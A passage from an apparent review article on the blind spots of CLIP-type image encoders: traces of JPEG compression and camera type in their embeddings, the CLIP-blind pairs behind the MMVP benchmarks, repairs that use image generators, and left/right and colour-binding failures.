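For each property, the researchers gave every training photograph one version at random and trained a linear classifier to predict the version from the embedding alone. A linear classifier computes one weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates for each possible answer and picks the largest, so it does little analysis of its own. Because the versions were random, a photograph's subject gave no clue to its version, and a classifier could beat guessing only by using traces of the processing.

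On ImageNet, contrastive vision-language models could identify JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Interpolation was the hardest property to identify, though the best models still scored well above 25%. A contrastive model with a ConvNeXt image encoder, a recent convolutional design, did best on all four properties. ConvNeXt models trained on class labels also scored high, while encoders trained on images alone generally did worst.

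Ramos and colleagues call these variations subtle and often imperceptible, but they report no test with observers, and some of the changes are not that subtle. Their sharpening formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{sharp}(I)=\alpha I+(1-\alpha)\,\text{blur}(I)=I+(\alpha-1)\big(I-\text{blur}(I)\big)$$

where I is the picture and the last bracket is its fine detail. At the strongest setting, α = 4, the formula adds three times the fine detail on top of what was there, which many people would notice. The JPEG result is better evidence of an unseen influence, since few people could tell quality 85 from quality 95 in an ordinary photograph.

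### Which camera took the photograph

A researcher can compress a picture after it is taken but can't change which camera took it. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr along with their Exif data, a record of the camera and its settings that is saved in each file. They included at most ten photographs per user per month, and no photographer's work appeared in both the training and test sets.

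People may use long lenses for birds and phones for meals, so a classifier could guess the camera type from the subject of the photograph. To prevent this, the team covered the central 90% of each photograph, which reduced the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet classes almost to chance. With most of the contrastive models, a classifier could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time from the border alone, compared with 50% for guessing.

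In a revised version of the paper, Ramos and colleagues cropped the photographs identically for all encoders, then covered 95% of each one. All the contrastive models identified the camera's manufacturer from nine options with over 20% accuracy, and some passed 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. But the gaps between the types of encoder narrowed, and encoders trained on images alone did best on some camera settings. Camera traces therefore seem common in image encoders generally, and this test provides weaker evidence that CLIP-type models are especially prone to them than the first version suggested.

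The models differ more clearly in their embeddings' nearest neighbours. For CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, 70.1% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same camera category (smartphone or not). The lowest figure the paper gives for a contrastive model is 58.6%, for a SigLIP encoder. No non-contrastive encoder exceeded 58.0%.

These were whole photographs, so their subjects could have contributed to the accuracy. Classifiers did name camera settings more accurately from uncovered pictures. However, a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet's labels scored only 52.8% on the same photographs. If the subject explained most of CLIP's 70%, that model should have scored higher too, unless CLIP picks up differences in subject or style that ImageNet's classes don't require.

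### One scene, two cameras

To keep the subject the same, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 scenes and objects twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They took both photographs from the same angle, with automatic settings and no flash. They then ran two versions of a test that used one photograph from a pair as a query to search a collection for the other.

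Suppose the query is a phone picture of a bench, and the right answer is the older camera's picture of the same bench. The rest of the collection shows other things. In one version, those pictures all come from the older camera. In the other, they all come from phones, so the right answer is the only picture that doesn't share the query's camera type. A search that depended only on the subject would do equally well in both.

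All 47 encoders did worse in the second version, and the contrastive models lost the most. A contrastive model that almost always ranked the right photograph first could drop below 85% when the wrong photographs shared the query's camera type. The paper says the encoders consistently fail to find the match, which is an overstatement, because even a strongly affected model is right most of the time. Still, this is a poor result for a search that should be trivial, and a program that removes near-duplicates would have the same difficulty.

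The test doesn't separate the type of camera from its age. According to Ramos and colleagues, the older cameras date from 2004 to 2014 and nearly all the phones from 2018 or later. An older camera and a phone may also render colour and shadow differently enough for a person to notice, but people would not mistake a different object for the bench.

### Five ways to arrange a collection

Ramos and colleagues ran a similar test on classification for the processing traces. They gave each test image the most common class among its ten nearest neighbours in the training set (on iNaturalist, the class of the single nearest one), and they processed the training set in five ways.

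| Set-up | Training images of the right class | Training images of other classes | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | Same processing as the test image | Same | Baseline |
| All-diff | Different | Different | Typically slightly lower |
| Uniform | Random | Random | Typically slightly lower |
| Pos-same | Same | Different | Higher in sensitive models |
| Neg-same | Different | Same | Lower in sensitive models |

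JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no significant difference. The contrastive models were affected most. For one query to a contrastive ConvNeXt model, four of the ten nearest neighbours had the right class at baseline. This rose to eight when images of the right class shared the query's JPEG settings, and fell to two when images of the wrong classes shared them.

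This pattern would arise if the similarity of two images were the sum of a part that depends on their subjects and a bonus b for having the same processing. Every training image gets the bonus in all-same and none does in all-diff, so the bonus doesn't change the ranking in either case. Only the right images get it in pos-same, and only the wrong ones get it in neg-same, where a wrong image overtakes a right one whenever its subject is less similar to the query's by less than b. A conventional robustness test would miss most of this effect because it is an all-diff test, in which all the test images are processed differently from the training images.

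The two extreme set-ups required a new training set for every test image, so they show the worst that processing can do to a nearest-neighbour search, not what a user should expect. The uniform set-up is closer to an ordinary mixed collection, and there processing did little harm. Something like neg-same could still arise for particular images. If someone searches an archive with a picture that a messaging app has compressed, other pictures from the same app get a similarity boost that uncompressed pictures of the same subject don't.

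### Labels chosen by text

These results don't carry over directly to CLIP's zero-shot labels, because a class description has no JPEG quality to share with the image. If compression moves an image's embedding by $d$, the margin between two classes with text embeddings $t_0$ and $t_1$ changes by $d\cdot(t_0-t_1)$. A linear classifier may easily detect this shift even if it is almost perpendicular to $t_0-t_1$, in which case the margin barely changes and the label will usually stay the same. So we can't infer how often compression changes a zero-shot label from the 80% accuracy in naming JPEG settings.

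Ramos and colleagues tested class predictions only through nearest neighbours. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (Chen, Namboodiri and Padget, 2023) had already reported tests of text-based labels with all of OpenAI's image encoders. The researchers compressed the test images of two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and had CLIP choose among sentences of the form "This is an image of a {CLS}." The scores below are average precision over the ten classes.

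| Encoder and dataset | Original | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 54.6% | 46.9% | 35.6% |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 72.1% | 61.6% | 47.6% |
| ViT-L/14, CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 86.0% | 77.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 94.8% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/32, STL-10 | 97.2% | 95.7% | 93.4% | 88.0% |
| ViT-L/14, STL-10 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 95.9% |

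The losses on CIFAR-10 are alarming, but people could probably see the compression damage behind them. The pictures are only 32 pixels on a side, and JPEG compresses an image in blocks of eight by eight pixels. When CLIP's preprocessing enlarges the compressed picture to 224 pixels, each block becomes 56 pixels wide, and the errors inside it grow in proportion. Losses are far smaller on STL-10, whose pictures are 96 pixels on a side. At quality 75, the only setting here that Ramos and colleagues also used, the nine encoders lost between 0.4 and 2.8 points on STL-10. Losses may be smaller still on large photographs, because preprocessing shrinks them and averages away some of the damage.

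Compression doesn't always make a label worse. The ViT-B/32 labelled one photograph of a ship "automobile" at its original quality and at 75 and 50, then correctly called it a ship at 25. A truck went the other way. The probability of "truck" fell from about 90% to 74%, 31% and 6%, and the label became "automobile" and finally "ship". (The paper prints 9.35% for the uncompressed truck, but its own figures for the change in loss imply 90%.)

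Compression also affects text-based labels, though the average effect is small for pictures of reasonable size and quality. Camera type has not been tested in this way.

### What CLIP's developers noticed about resizing

While building CLIP, OpenAI's team tried to find duplicate images by looking up their nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space. According to an appendix to the original 2021 paper, the team repeatedly saw that pictures with fine texture, such as fur or stripes, could have surprisingly low similarity to copies resized with a different algorithm. The two algorithms were bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, and nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies a single pixel.

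Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that interpolation hardly affects classification. Ramos and colleagues did not include nearest-neighbour resizing, changed sizes by at most 20%, and averaged over all kinds of pictures. Copying single pixels from a striped shirt can produce jagged edges and false patterns, so in some of OpenAI's cases a person might have seen a difference too. The appendix gives no similarity figures and no count of the affected images.

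The team solved its problem by training a separate ResNet-50 to recognise altered copies of images. They trained it on about 30 million images, which they altered with random crops, small rotations, colour changes, JPEG compression and resizing with randomly chosen algorithms. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on this training task. When training CLIP itself, the team altered the images only by random cropping.

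### Why the traces are there

Ramos and colleagues suspect that one of the main causes of the traces is CLIP-type training's weak augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Encoders trained on images alone are usually trained to treat heavily altered copies of a picture as the same picture. To test the idea, Ramos and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 by CLIP's method with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. The augmentations greatly reduced both the traces of processing and their influence on classification. They had a smaller and less consistent effect on camera traces. SigLIP doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because it records less about properties such as JPEG compression than other contrastive models do, even though its training used no heavy augmentation either.

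Weak augmentation explains why a trace survives training but not why a model would learn it. In August 2026, the same group proposed a reason in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026): processing and camera settings correlate with the subject in the training data, so the traces help the model guess the right text. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of web images with captions, still carry Exif data. Among these, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land, so the marks of a long lens can help the model match a photograph to its caption.

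To test this, the group chose three sets of 6.4 million images from Re-LAION-2B, with a strong, natural or weak association between camera settings and topic, and trained a ResNet-50 on each with CLIP's loss. In the paired-photograph search, camera type interfered most with the model trained on the strong set and tended to interfere least with the one trained on the weak set. Results for predicting the settings from the embedding were less conclusive.

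In a second experiment, the researchers linked JPEG settings to ImageNet classes and trained a ResNet-50 on the class labels. The stronger the link, the easier it was to recover the JPEG settings from the model's embeddings. Resizing, camera make and aperture also became easier to recover, although the researchers had not linked them to anything. The model had apparently learned to use faint pixel patterns in general. Together, the experiments are good evidence that such correlations make models sensitive to these patterns, but they don't show how much of the sensitivity in OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI's private training data.

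### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies. The first applies the same set of augmentations during training. The second leaves the encoder unchanged and multiplies its embeddings by a learned matrix. They first train a classifier to predict the JPEG settings from the embeddings. They then train the matrix to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, to push apart the embeddings of images that share JPEG settings, and to keep every embedding close to its original. They alternate these two steps ten times.

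The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet labels. "Gap" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the pos-same and neg-same set-ups.

| Remedy | JPEG settings named correctly | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 78.2% |
| Augmentations | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 77.3% |
| Added matrix | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
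| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 76.5% |

The two together almost closed the gaps but lowered class accuracy by 1.7 points, and the JPEG settings remained partly readable. The added matrix also reduced sensitivity in CLIP and SigLIP without lowering their accuracy in nearest-neighbour classification. It was trained only on JPEG settings but weakened other traces as well.

For CLIP's zero-shot labels there is a complication. If A is the matrix, an image's score for class k becomes

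$$(Av)\cdot t_k=v\cdot(A^{\top}t_k)$$

which is what one would get by leaving the image alone and changing every class description. The training keeps the new image embeddings close to the old ones, but it involves no text, and Stojnić and colleagues don't report a test with class descriptions. Anyone who wanted to use the matrix for zero-shot labelling would have to check that the labels survive it.

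Removing the traces may also make AI-generated images harder to detect, because sensitivity to faint pixel patterns helps with that task. Stojnić and colleagues found that models trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their class were better at it than a model trained on ordinary ImageNet. But a detector that relies on CLIP's embeddings may partly be detecting how the files were saved. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) tries to rule this out by re-saving every image as a PNG, and reports a cosine similarity of 1 between the old and new embeddings. However, PNG is lossless, so the new file has the same pixels as the old one, including any damage from earlier JPEG compression. Applying the same lossy compression to both the human and AI-generated images would have been a more demanding test.

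## Different pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically

CLIP-blind pairs, which are visibly different pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically, also occur among ordinary, unaltered photographs. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for such pairs and built two benchmarks from them. On the benchmark for CLIP models, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 got only 19.3% of the pairs right, while random guessing would get 25%. Later fixes have raised this score to about a third, but some of them made the model much less accurate on ordinary tasks.

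### Searching with a second encoder

Most pictures with similar CLIP embeddings look alike, so Tong and colleagues needed an automatic way to set those aside. They used Meta's DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. It learned to produce matching outputs for differently cropped and altered views of the same picture, and to fill in hidden patches. Because DINOv2 was trained without captions, nothing in its training would lead it to neglect details that captions rarely mention. Tong and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that image-only encoders capture more visual detail.

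The team took images from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures, and embedded them with the ViT-L/14 versions of both models. They kept the pairs x, y for which

$$\cos\big(f_{\text{CLIP}}(x),f_{\text{CLIP}}(y)\big)>0.95\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(f_{\text{DINOv2}}(x),f_{\text{DINOv2}}(y)\big)<0.6$$

The two embeddings in a blind pair are less than 18 degrees apart in CLIP and more than 53 degrees apart in DINOv2. In the earlier example, a turn of five and a half degrees was enough to change the label from "cat" to "dog", so a blind pair can sometimes still be separated in CLIP. Whether CLIP's embeddings have lost the missing detail or still contain it unused is a separate question.

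Tong and colleagues used DINOv2 only to find candidate pairs. They then looked through the pairs by hand and wrote a question about a visible difference in each.

### One pair, and two benchmarks with similar names

MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) is a benchmark for multimodal language models, with 150 pairs of images and 300 questions that each have two possible answers. One pair shows a flower from the top and from the side, and the question for each photograph is which view it shows. Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4V, Gemini, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP about each photograph separately. Two of the models answered "top" for both photographs, and the other two answered "side" for both.

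All four models were right about one photograph and wrong about the other, so none got credit for the pair. MMVP measures pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both answers are correct. This keeps a model from scoring 50% by giving the same answer to every question, and it lowers the score for random guessing to 25%.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which puts their pair accuracy between 91.4% and 95.7%, depending on how their mistakes were spread across the pairs. GPT-4V, the best model in the test, reached 38.7%, and most of the others scored below 25%.

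CLIP can't answer questions, so Tong and colleagues made a separate benchmark for it, MMVP-VLM, which uses short descriptions. They used GPT-4 to identify nine general patterns in the MMVP questions, such as counting and viewpoint. They then collected 15 image pairs for each pattern, adding new ones where MMVP had too few. A model gets a pair right if it matches both descriptions to the correct pictures. Some later papers also call this benchmark "MMVP", but MMVP-VLM has 135 pairs and MMVP has 150, and scores on the two are not comparable.

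### What the CLIP models scored

Tong and colleagues tested ten CLIP-type models on MMVP-VLM. The table gives the number of correct pairs, out of 15 per pattern, for OpenAI's model, for the largest model (EVA02, with five billion parameters) and for the most accurate (DFN, with one billion).

| Visual pattern | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | EVA02 ViT-bigE | DFN ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 2 | 3 |
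| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| State and condition | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Position and relation to other things | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Text | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| All 135 pairs | 26 (19.3%) | 45 (33.3%) | 53 (39.3%) |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state. EVA02's results fit this conclusion well. It has twelve times as many parameters as OpenAI's model but got at most five pairs right in each of the other seven patterns. The conclusion is less certain for viewpoint, because DFN and SigLIP both got eight of those pairs right. For state and condition, the training data seem to matter more than size, because a MetaCLIP model no larger than OpenAI's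 but trained on different data got ten pairs right.

How can a model do worse than guessing? Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the embeddings of the two pictures and $t_1$ and $t_2$ those of their descriptions. To get the pair right, the model needs

$$t_1\cdot(v_1-v_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad t_2\cdot(v_1-v_2)<0$$

The descriptions often differ by only a word or two, so their embeddings are usually close together and both products tend to have the same sign. The model then matches both descriptions to the same picture and fails the pair. A model that always did this would score 0%, so a score below 25% can mean just that the model doesn't respond to the difference. As in Mistral's test of small details, failures may come from the text embeddings as well as the image embeddings.

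### How much weight the scores can bear

The search used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so the benchmark consists largely of pictures on which that model was likely to fail. The pictures weren't selected this way for other models, which may explain part of their lead over OpenAI's model. A fair comparison would need a new search for each model. But selection can't explain the whole lead. MetaCLIP's two models and the smaller EVA model, which were not used in the search, scored between 23.0% and 25.2%. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 12.6% for OpenAI's own ViT-B/16.

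The benchmark is also small. One pair moves a pattern's score by 6.67 percentage points and the overall score by 0.74. Random guessing would get about 34 of the 135 pairs right, give or take five, so OpenAI's model, which got 26, is not clearly worse than chance. Scores for single patterns are even less certain. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 got eight colour pairs right, but the version for larger images got three. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 three times, changing only the random seed, and the three models got 16, 20 and 24 pairs right.

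Using DINOv2 to select candidate pairs limits what the search could find. This kind of training often includes views with altered colours, so DINOv2 probably gives similar embeddings to pictures that differ only in colour, and the search misses them. The benchmarks therefore show that blind pairs exist, and the volunteers' answers confirm that people can tell them apart, but neither measures how common such pairs are among ordinary photographs.

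### Teaching CLIP with an image generator

Several repairs use an image generator to make CLIP's image encoder record more detail. The earliest is DIVA, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion Feedback Helps CLIP See Better*. It relies on a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Such a model learns by receiving a picture with added noise and predicting what the noise was, usually with a text prompt as a hint. DIVA replaces the prompt with CLIP's features of the picture, leaves the diffusion model's weights as they are, and trains CLIP's image encoder E to minimise

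$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_G(x_t,t,E(x))\rVert^2$$

Here x is the picture, ε the added noise, $x_t$ the noisy picture at step t, and $\epsilon_G$ the diffusion model's prediction. The diffusion model can predict the noise more accurately if the features record that the flower faces the camera than if it has to infer this from a noisy picture. Training therefore rewards the encoder for recording the viewpoint, whether or not a caption would mention it. DIVA raised the MMVP-VLM score of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 19.3% to 25.9%.

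DIVA's diffusion model expects text embeddings from a different space, so CLIP's features first have to pass through an extra layer that translates them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, argue that this layer absorbs some of what the encoder should learn. They use unCLIP instead, a generator that already takes CLIP's image embeddings as input. Their argument starts from the information that an embedding carries about its picture:

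$$I(x;E(x))=H(x)-H(x\mid E(x))$$

H(x) is the uncertainty about a picture before one knows anything about it, and training the encoder can't change it. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known, which the loss above approximately measures. Reducing this term makes the picture more predictable from its embedding. With unCLIP frozen, the encoder reached 32.6%. It reached only 16.3% when Li and colleagues put a randomly initialised translation layer between the two, and 27.4% when they trained the generator along with the encoder.

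*GenHancer* (Ma, Ge and colleagues, 2025) got almost the same result, 31.9%, with a much smaller generator trained from scratch. The generator receives only the single vector that summarises the whole picture. Adding even a tenth of the vectors for individual patches made the encoder much worse on MMVP-VLM, because the patch vectors contain so much of the picture that the generator can reconstruct it without a better summary.

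The two teams disagree about whether better reconstructions mean a better encoder. Li and colleagues found that they do, as long as the generator stays frozen. Ma and colleagues found that they often don't, but they scored the reconstructions using CLIP, which makes the scores unreliable for details that CLIP misses.

### What the repairs cost

The reconstruction loss involves no text, so the image embeddings can drift away from the class descriptions that decide zero-shot labels. Li and colleagues found that un2CLIP lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 62.4%. They had expected a drop, because an encoder names classes better when it discards the details that un2CLIP restores. But un2CLIP improved searches for photographs by caption on the Flickr30K collection, where the right photograph was among the top five results 90.1% of the time, up from 87.3%.

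The published figures for GenHancer conflict. Ma and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 75.6%, with no loss. Li and colleagues tested GenHancer's published weights and measured 40.2%, with similarly large drops on other datasets, such as from 77.9% to 21.0% on car models. In *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found damage, using a test that involves no text. They grouped ImageNet pictures by their embeddings alone and checked the groups against the true classes. Accuracy was 53% with the original encoder and 26% with GenHancer's. The loss is therefore probably real, at least for the weights these teams tested, though it is unclear where the 75.6% came from. DIVA did no such damage in either test, but it had also changed the encoder less.

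Han and colleagues tried to avoid the loss with DCR, which applies a contrastive loss to the diffusion model's noise predictions to keep different pictures apart. The prediction made from a picture's own features should resemble the true noise and the prediction made from an altered copy of the picture, and it should differ from predictions made from other pictures. DCR scored 33.3% on MMVP-VLM, and its average accuracy in grouping pictures across six datasets rose from 61% to 67%. When they instead added a contrastive loss directly to the reconstruction loss, the two losses pulled the encoder in conflicting directions in 86.3% of the training steps, and the MMVP-VLM score was only 23.0%.

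GenHancer, un2CLIP and DCR got 43, 44 and 45 pairs right. These scores are too close to rank the methods, because a new random seed can change the result on this benchmark by several pairs. The scores were also hard to reproduce. In November 2026, the DCR team published a follow-up, *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which retrained DIVA and GenHancer from public code and also added DCR's loss to each.

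| OpenAI ViT-L/14 with | Score first published | Score in the retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 19.3% | – |
| DIVA | 25.9% | 21.5% |
| GenHancer | 31.9% | 25.2% |
| un2CLIP | 32.6% | – |
| DCR | 33.3% | 22.2% with DIVA, 25.2% with GenHancer |

The follow-up's own method, pAUCGR, turns the contrast into a ranking. It penalises the encoder unless the prediction from an altered copy resembles the original prediction more than predictions from other pictures do, by a margin. It leaves out other pictures whose predictions are more than 0.9 similar to the original, since they may well show the same thing. Adding pAUCGR to DIVA raised the score to 24.4%, a gain of four pairs, and adding it to GenHancer raised the score to 27.4%, a gain of three.

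The effect on ordinary classification was much larger. A MetaCLIP model retrained with GenHancer averaged 20.7% accuracy over 26 classification datasets, and adding pAUCGR raised this to 72.4%. For a SigLIP model with DIVA, the average rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. These comparisons may overstate the benefit of pAUCGR, because the low starting points come from the team's own retraining, while DIVA's published weights for OpenAI's model had lost no accuracy on ImageNet.

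Two other repairs from 2026 use DINOv2 as a teacher and need no generator. Wang, Li and colleagues' ComCLIP trains CLIP on captions again, keeps its embeddings near the old ones, and teaches it which pictures DINOv2 embeds similarly. Over three runs, it raised the MMVP-VLM score of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 17.8% to 24.2%. (The starting score is two pairs lower than in Tong and colleagues' test of the same model.) It also raised mean accuracy on 12 classification datasets from 66.1% to 67.8%. *Revisiting Visual Representation Enhancement of VLMs via Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) reports 25.9% on MMVP-VLM for a related method, with no loss in matching pictures to captions. But MMVP-VLM consists mostly of pairs that DINOv2 embeds differently, so a model trained to imitate DINOv2 has an advantage on it that may not carry over to other visible differences.

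Replacing the encoder helps more than repairing it. Unrepaired SigLIP, which had an ImageNet accuracy of 82.0%, scored 37.8%, more than every repaired version of OpenAI's model. A version of GenHancer raised SigLIP's score to 45.2%, or 61 of the 135 pairs.

### Do language models inherit the errors?

Tong and colleagues suspected that multimodal language models fail on MMVP because they receive their images through CLIP. They compared CLIP's accuracy on each of the nine patterns with that of the language models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both built on CLIP-type encoders. These figures are rough because there are only nine patterns. With so few, a measured 0.71 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Gemini and Google's earlier chatbot Bard also had correlations above 0.7, while GPT-4V's was 0.31. Tong and colleagues take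 Bard's result as a sign that closed models have the same weakness. It could also mean that some patterns, such as counting, are hard for any model, regardless of its encoder.

Changing the encoder is a better test of the cause. The original LLaVA scored 5.5% on MMVP. When Tong and colleagues mixed its CLIP features with DINOv2's in a ratio of one to three, the score rose to 18.7%, but LLaVA became worse at following instructions. When they instead gave the language model both sets of features, interleaved by position, it scored 16.7% and followed instructions as well as before. Using larger images also gives the language model more features, but it raised the score only to 6.0%.

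The encoder is only part of the reason the original LLaVA scored 5.5% on MMVP. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% with the same type of CLIP encoder, after training on about four times as many instruction examples. That gain is larger than any from adding DINOv2. The original LLaVA also scored exactly 50.0 on POPE, a balanced set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, which is what a model that always said "yes" would score. Its low MMVP score therefore probably reflects a tendency to repeat the same answer as well as poor features.

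Tong and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers for GPT-4V, and its score hardly changed (40.3% instead of 38.7%). They conclude that the errors come from vision and not from the language model. The test does rule out a preference for one answer letter, but a language model can also fail to use a detail that the encoder supplies. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this in *VisualScratchpad* for an MMVP picture of a cup in a mittened hand.

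Repaired encoders also help LLaVA-1.5 if its training is repeated with the new encoder. The version with 7 billion parameters rose from 24.7% to 31.3% with DIVA, 30.7% with GenHancer, and 31.3% with both un2CLIP and DCR. These four results differ by at most one pair, so the later encoders' lead of several points over DIVA on MMVP-VLM did not carry over to LLaVA-1.5. The version with 13 billion parameters rose from 30.7% to 36.7% with GenHancer.

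These scores are a poor guide to the leading multimodal models of late 2026. GPT-4V's 38.7% dates from 2023, and even the repair papers from 2026 use LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Qwen3-VL, for example, started from SigLIP 2, whose predecessor scored about twice as high on MMVP-VLM as the CLIP model that Tong and colleagues used for their search.

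## Left and right, where the encoder holds what the label ignores

What'sUp, a benchmark of 820 photographs, tests whether a model can identify where one household object is in relation to another. It shows each pair of objects in every position, so a model gains nothing from having learned that cups are more often on tables than under them. In the left/right test, two photographs differ only in which side an object is on. The model chooses between a "left" and a "right" caption for each, and gets credit only if both choices are correct.

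Researchers gave this test to OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images. On the left/right pairs in subset A, one of the benchmark's two parts, it got 1.9% right, while guessing would get 25%. It chose the correct caption for 49.0% of the individual photographs. These figures imply that it chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of the pairs. CLIP therefore hardly responded to the change between the photographs. If it had mistaken left for right, it would have got both wrong.

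The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same CLIP encoder with the same frozen weights, got 93.2% of the same pairs right. CLIP's embeddings of the paired photographs had an average cosine similarity of over 0.99, according to an early version of the group's paper. That is well above the 0.95 that Tong and colleagues required when they searched for CLIP-blind pairs. The encoder must still have captured the difference somewhere, or LLaVA could not have answered correctly.

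### The vector CLIP uses and the vectors it leaves out

This encoder divides an image into 24 rows of 24 patches and produces a vector for each, called a patch token. It also produces one global token, which gathers information from all the patches. CLIP computes its embedding from the global token alone, while LLaVA's language model receives the 576 patch tokens.

The two models also differ in their training data and in the network that handles the text. The group changed each one separately to find out which difference matters.

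| Model | Left/right pairs correct, subset A |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA's training data | 2.0% |
| The same, with false captions that swap left and right | 1.0% |
| CLIP with a text encoder made from Llama 2, fine-tuned | 1.0% |
| The same, with the false captions | 2.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained on the global token only | 8.7% |

The test has about 100 pairs, and CLIP got between one and three of them right in every run. LLaVA's training data include about 14,000 captions that mention left or right, so a lack of examples is not the whole problem. The image encoder stayed frozen in these runs, but training it too raised SigLIP's score only from 1.9% to at most 3.9%. In the early version of the paper, the group reports one exception, where pair accuracy rose clearly after they combined the stronger text encoder, the false captions and a trainable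 image encoder. But the share of individual photographs labelled correctly did not rise. The model must therefore have got more pairs entirely wrong as well, having begun to respond to the change without learning which side was which.

The group then trained small layers that compare a caption with the patch tokens instead of the global token. Based on these experiments, they credit LLaVA's success to the patch tokens, position embeddings (which mark where in the image each patch was), and a weighting of the patches that depends on the text prompt. Position embeddings matter because averaging the patches gives the same result in any order. Using a separate vector for each word of the caption added little.

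The last row of the table is the most direct evidence. Changing only the visual input lowers accuracy from 93.2% to 8.7%, so most of what LLaVA uses to tell left from right must come from the patch tokens.

That doesn't prove that the global token contains nothing about left and right, because a language model can fail to use information it receives. Phi-3-V, another model on a frozen CLIP encoder, got only 13.7% of the front/behind pairs right in a question-and-answer version of the test, while LLaVA-1.5 got 97.1%. LLaVA-1.5's score shows that the depth information is there, but anyone who had tested only Phi-3-V might have concluded that the encoder discards it. On MMVP, a decoding method that gives the image more influence over the answer improved LLaVA-1.5 as much as DIVA's repaired encoder did.

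The group also turned LLaVA into an encoder that outputs a single vector per image, and compared that vector with captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. This encoder got 37.8% of the MMVP-VLM pairs right, against 20.7% for CLIP, but only 11.9% when they left the question out of its prompt. A single vector can evidently carry a fine detail if the prompt indicates which detail will matter before the model computes the vector, but CLIP computes its image embedding before it receives any class description.

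### Which object is red?

CLIP also mixes up which colour belongs to which object. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it chooses the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" about as often as the correct one. Researchers often say that it treats a scene as a bag of words, a list of its contents with no record of what belongs to what. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP's embeddings lack that record.

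The researchers used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. For each type of object, they trained a linear classifier to name its colour from CLIP's image embedding, the same vector that decides zero-shot labels. They tested the classifiers on pairs of coloured objects that had not occurred in training. On three sets of scenes, the classifiers named the right colour 95% to 99% of the time. On the same scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 50% to 56% of the time.

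With eight colours, blind guessing would be right one time in eight, but that is too low a bar. A classifier that knew both colours and not which object had which would already be right about half the time. In the scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, where the two objects sometimes share a colour, it would reach

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1+\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 56\%$$

Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder by rewarding it for recognising colours but not for connecting them with objects. A linear classifier that matched colours to objects scored 66% on this encoder's image embeddings and 96% on CLIP's. CLIP's embeddings therefore record which object has which colour, at least in simple scenes. Accuracy fell to about 60% as the number of objects increased towards ten, though the classifier then often had to name several colours correctly to get credit.

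If the image embedding records the pairing and the text embedding does too, the two may simply record it in different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by multiplying the text embeddings by a learned matrix A, so that the score becomes

$$v\cdot(A\,t)$$

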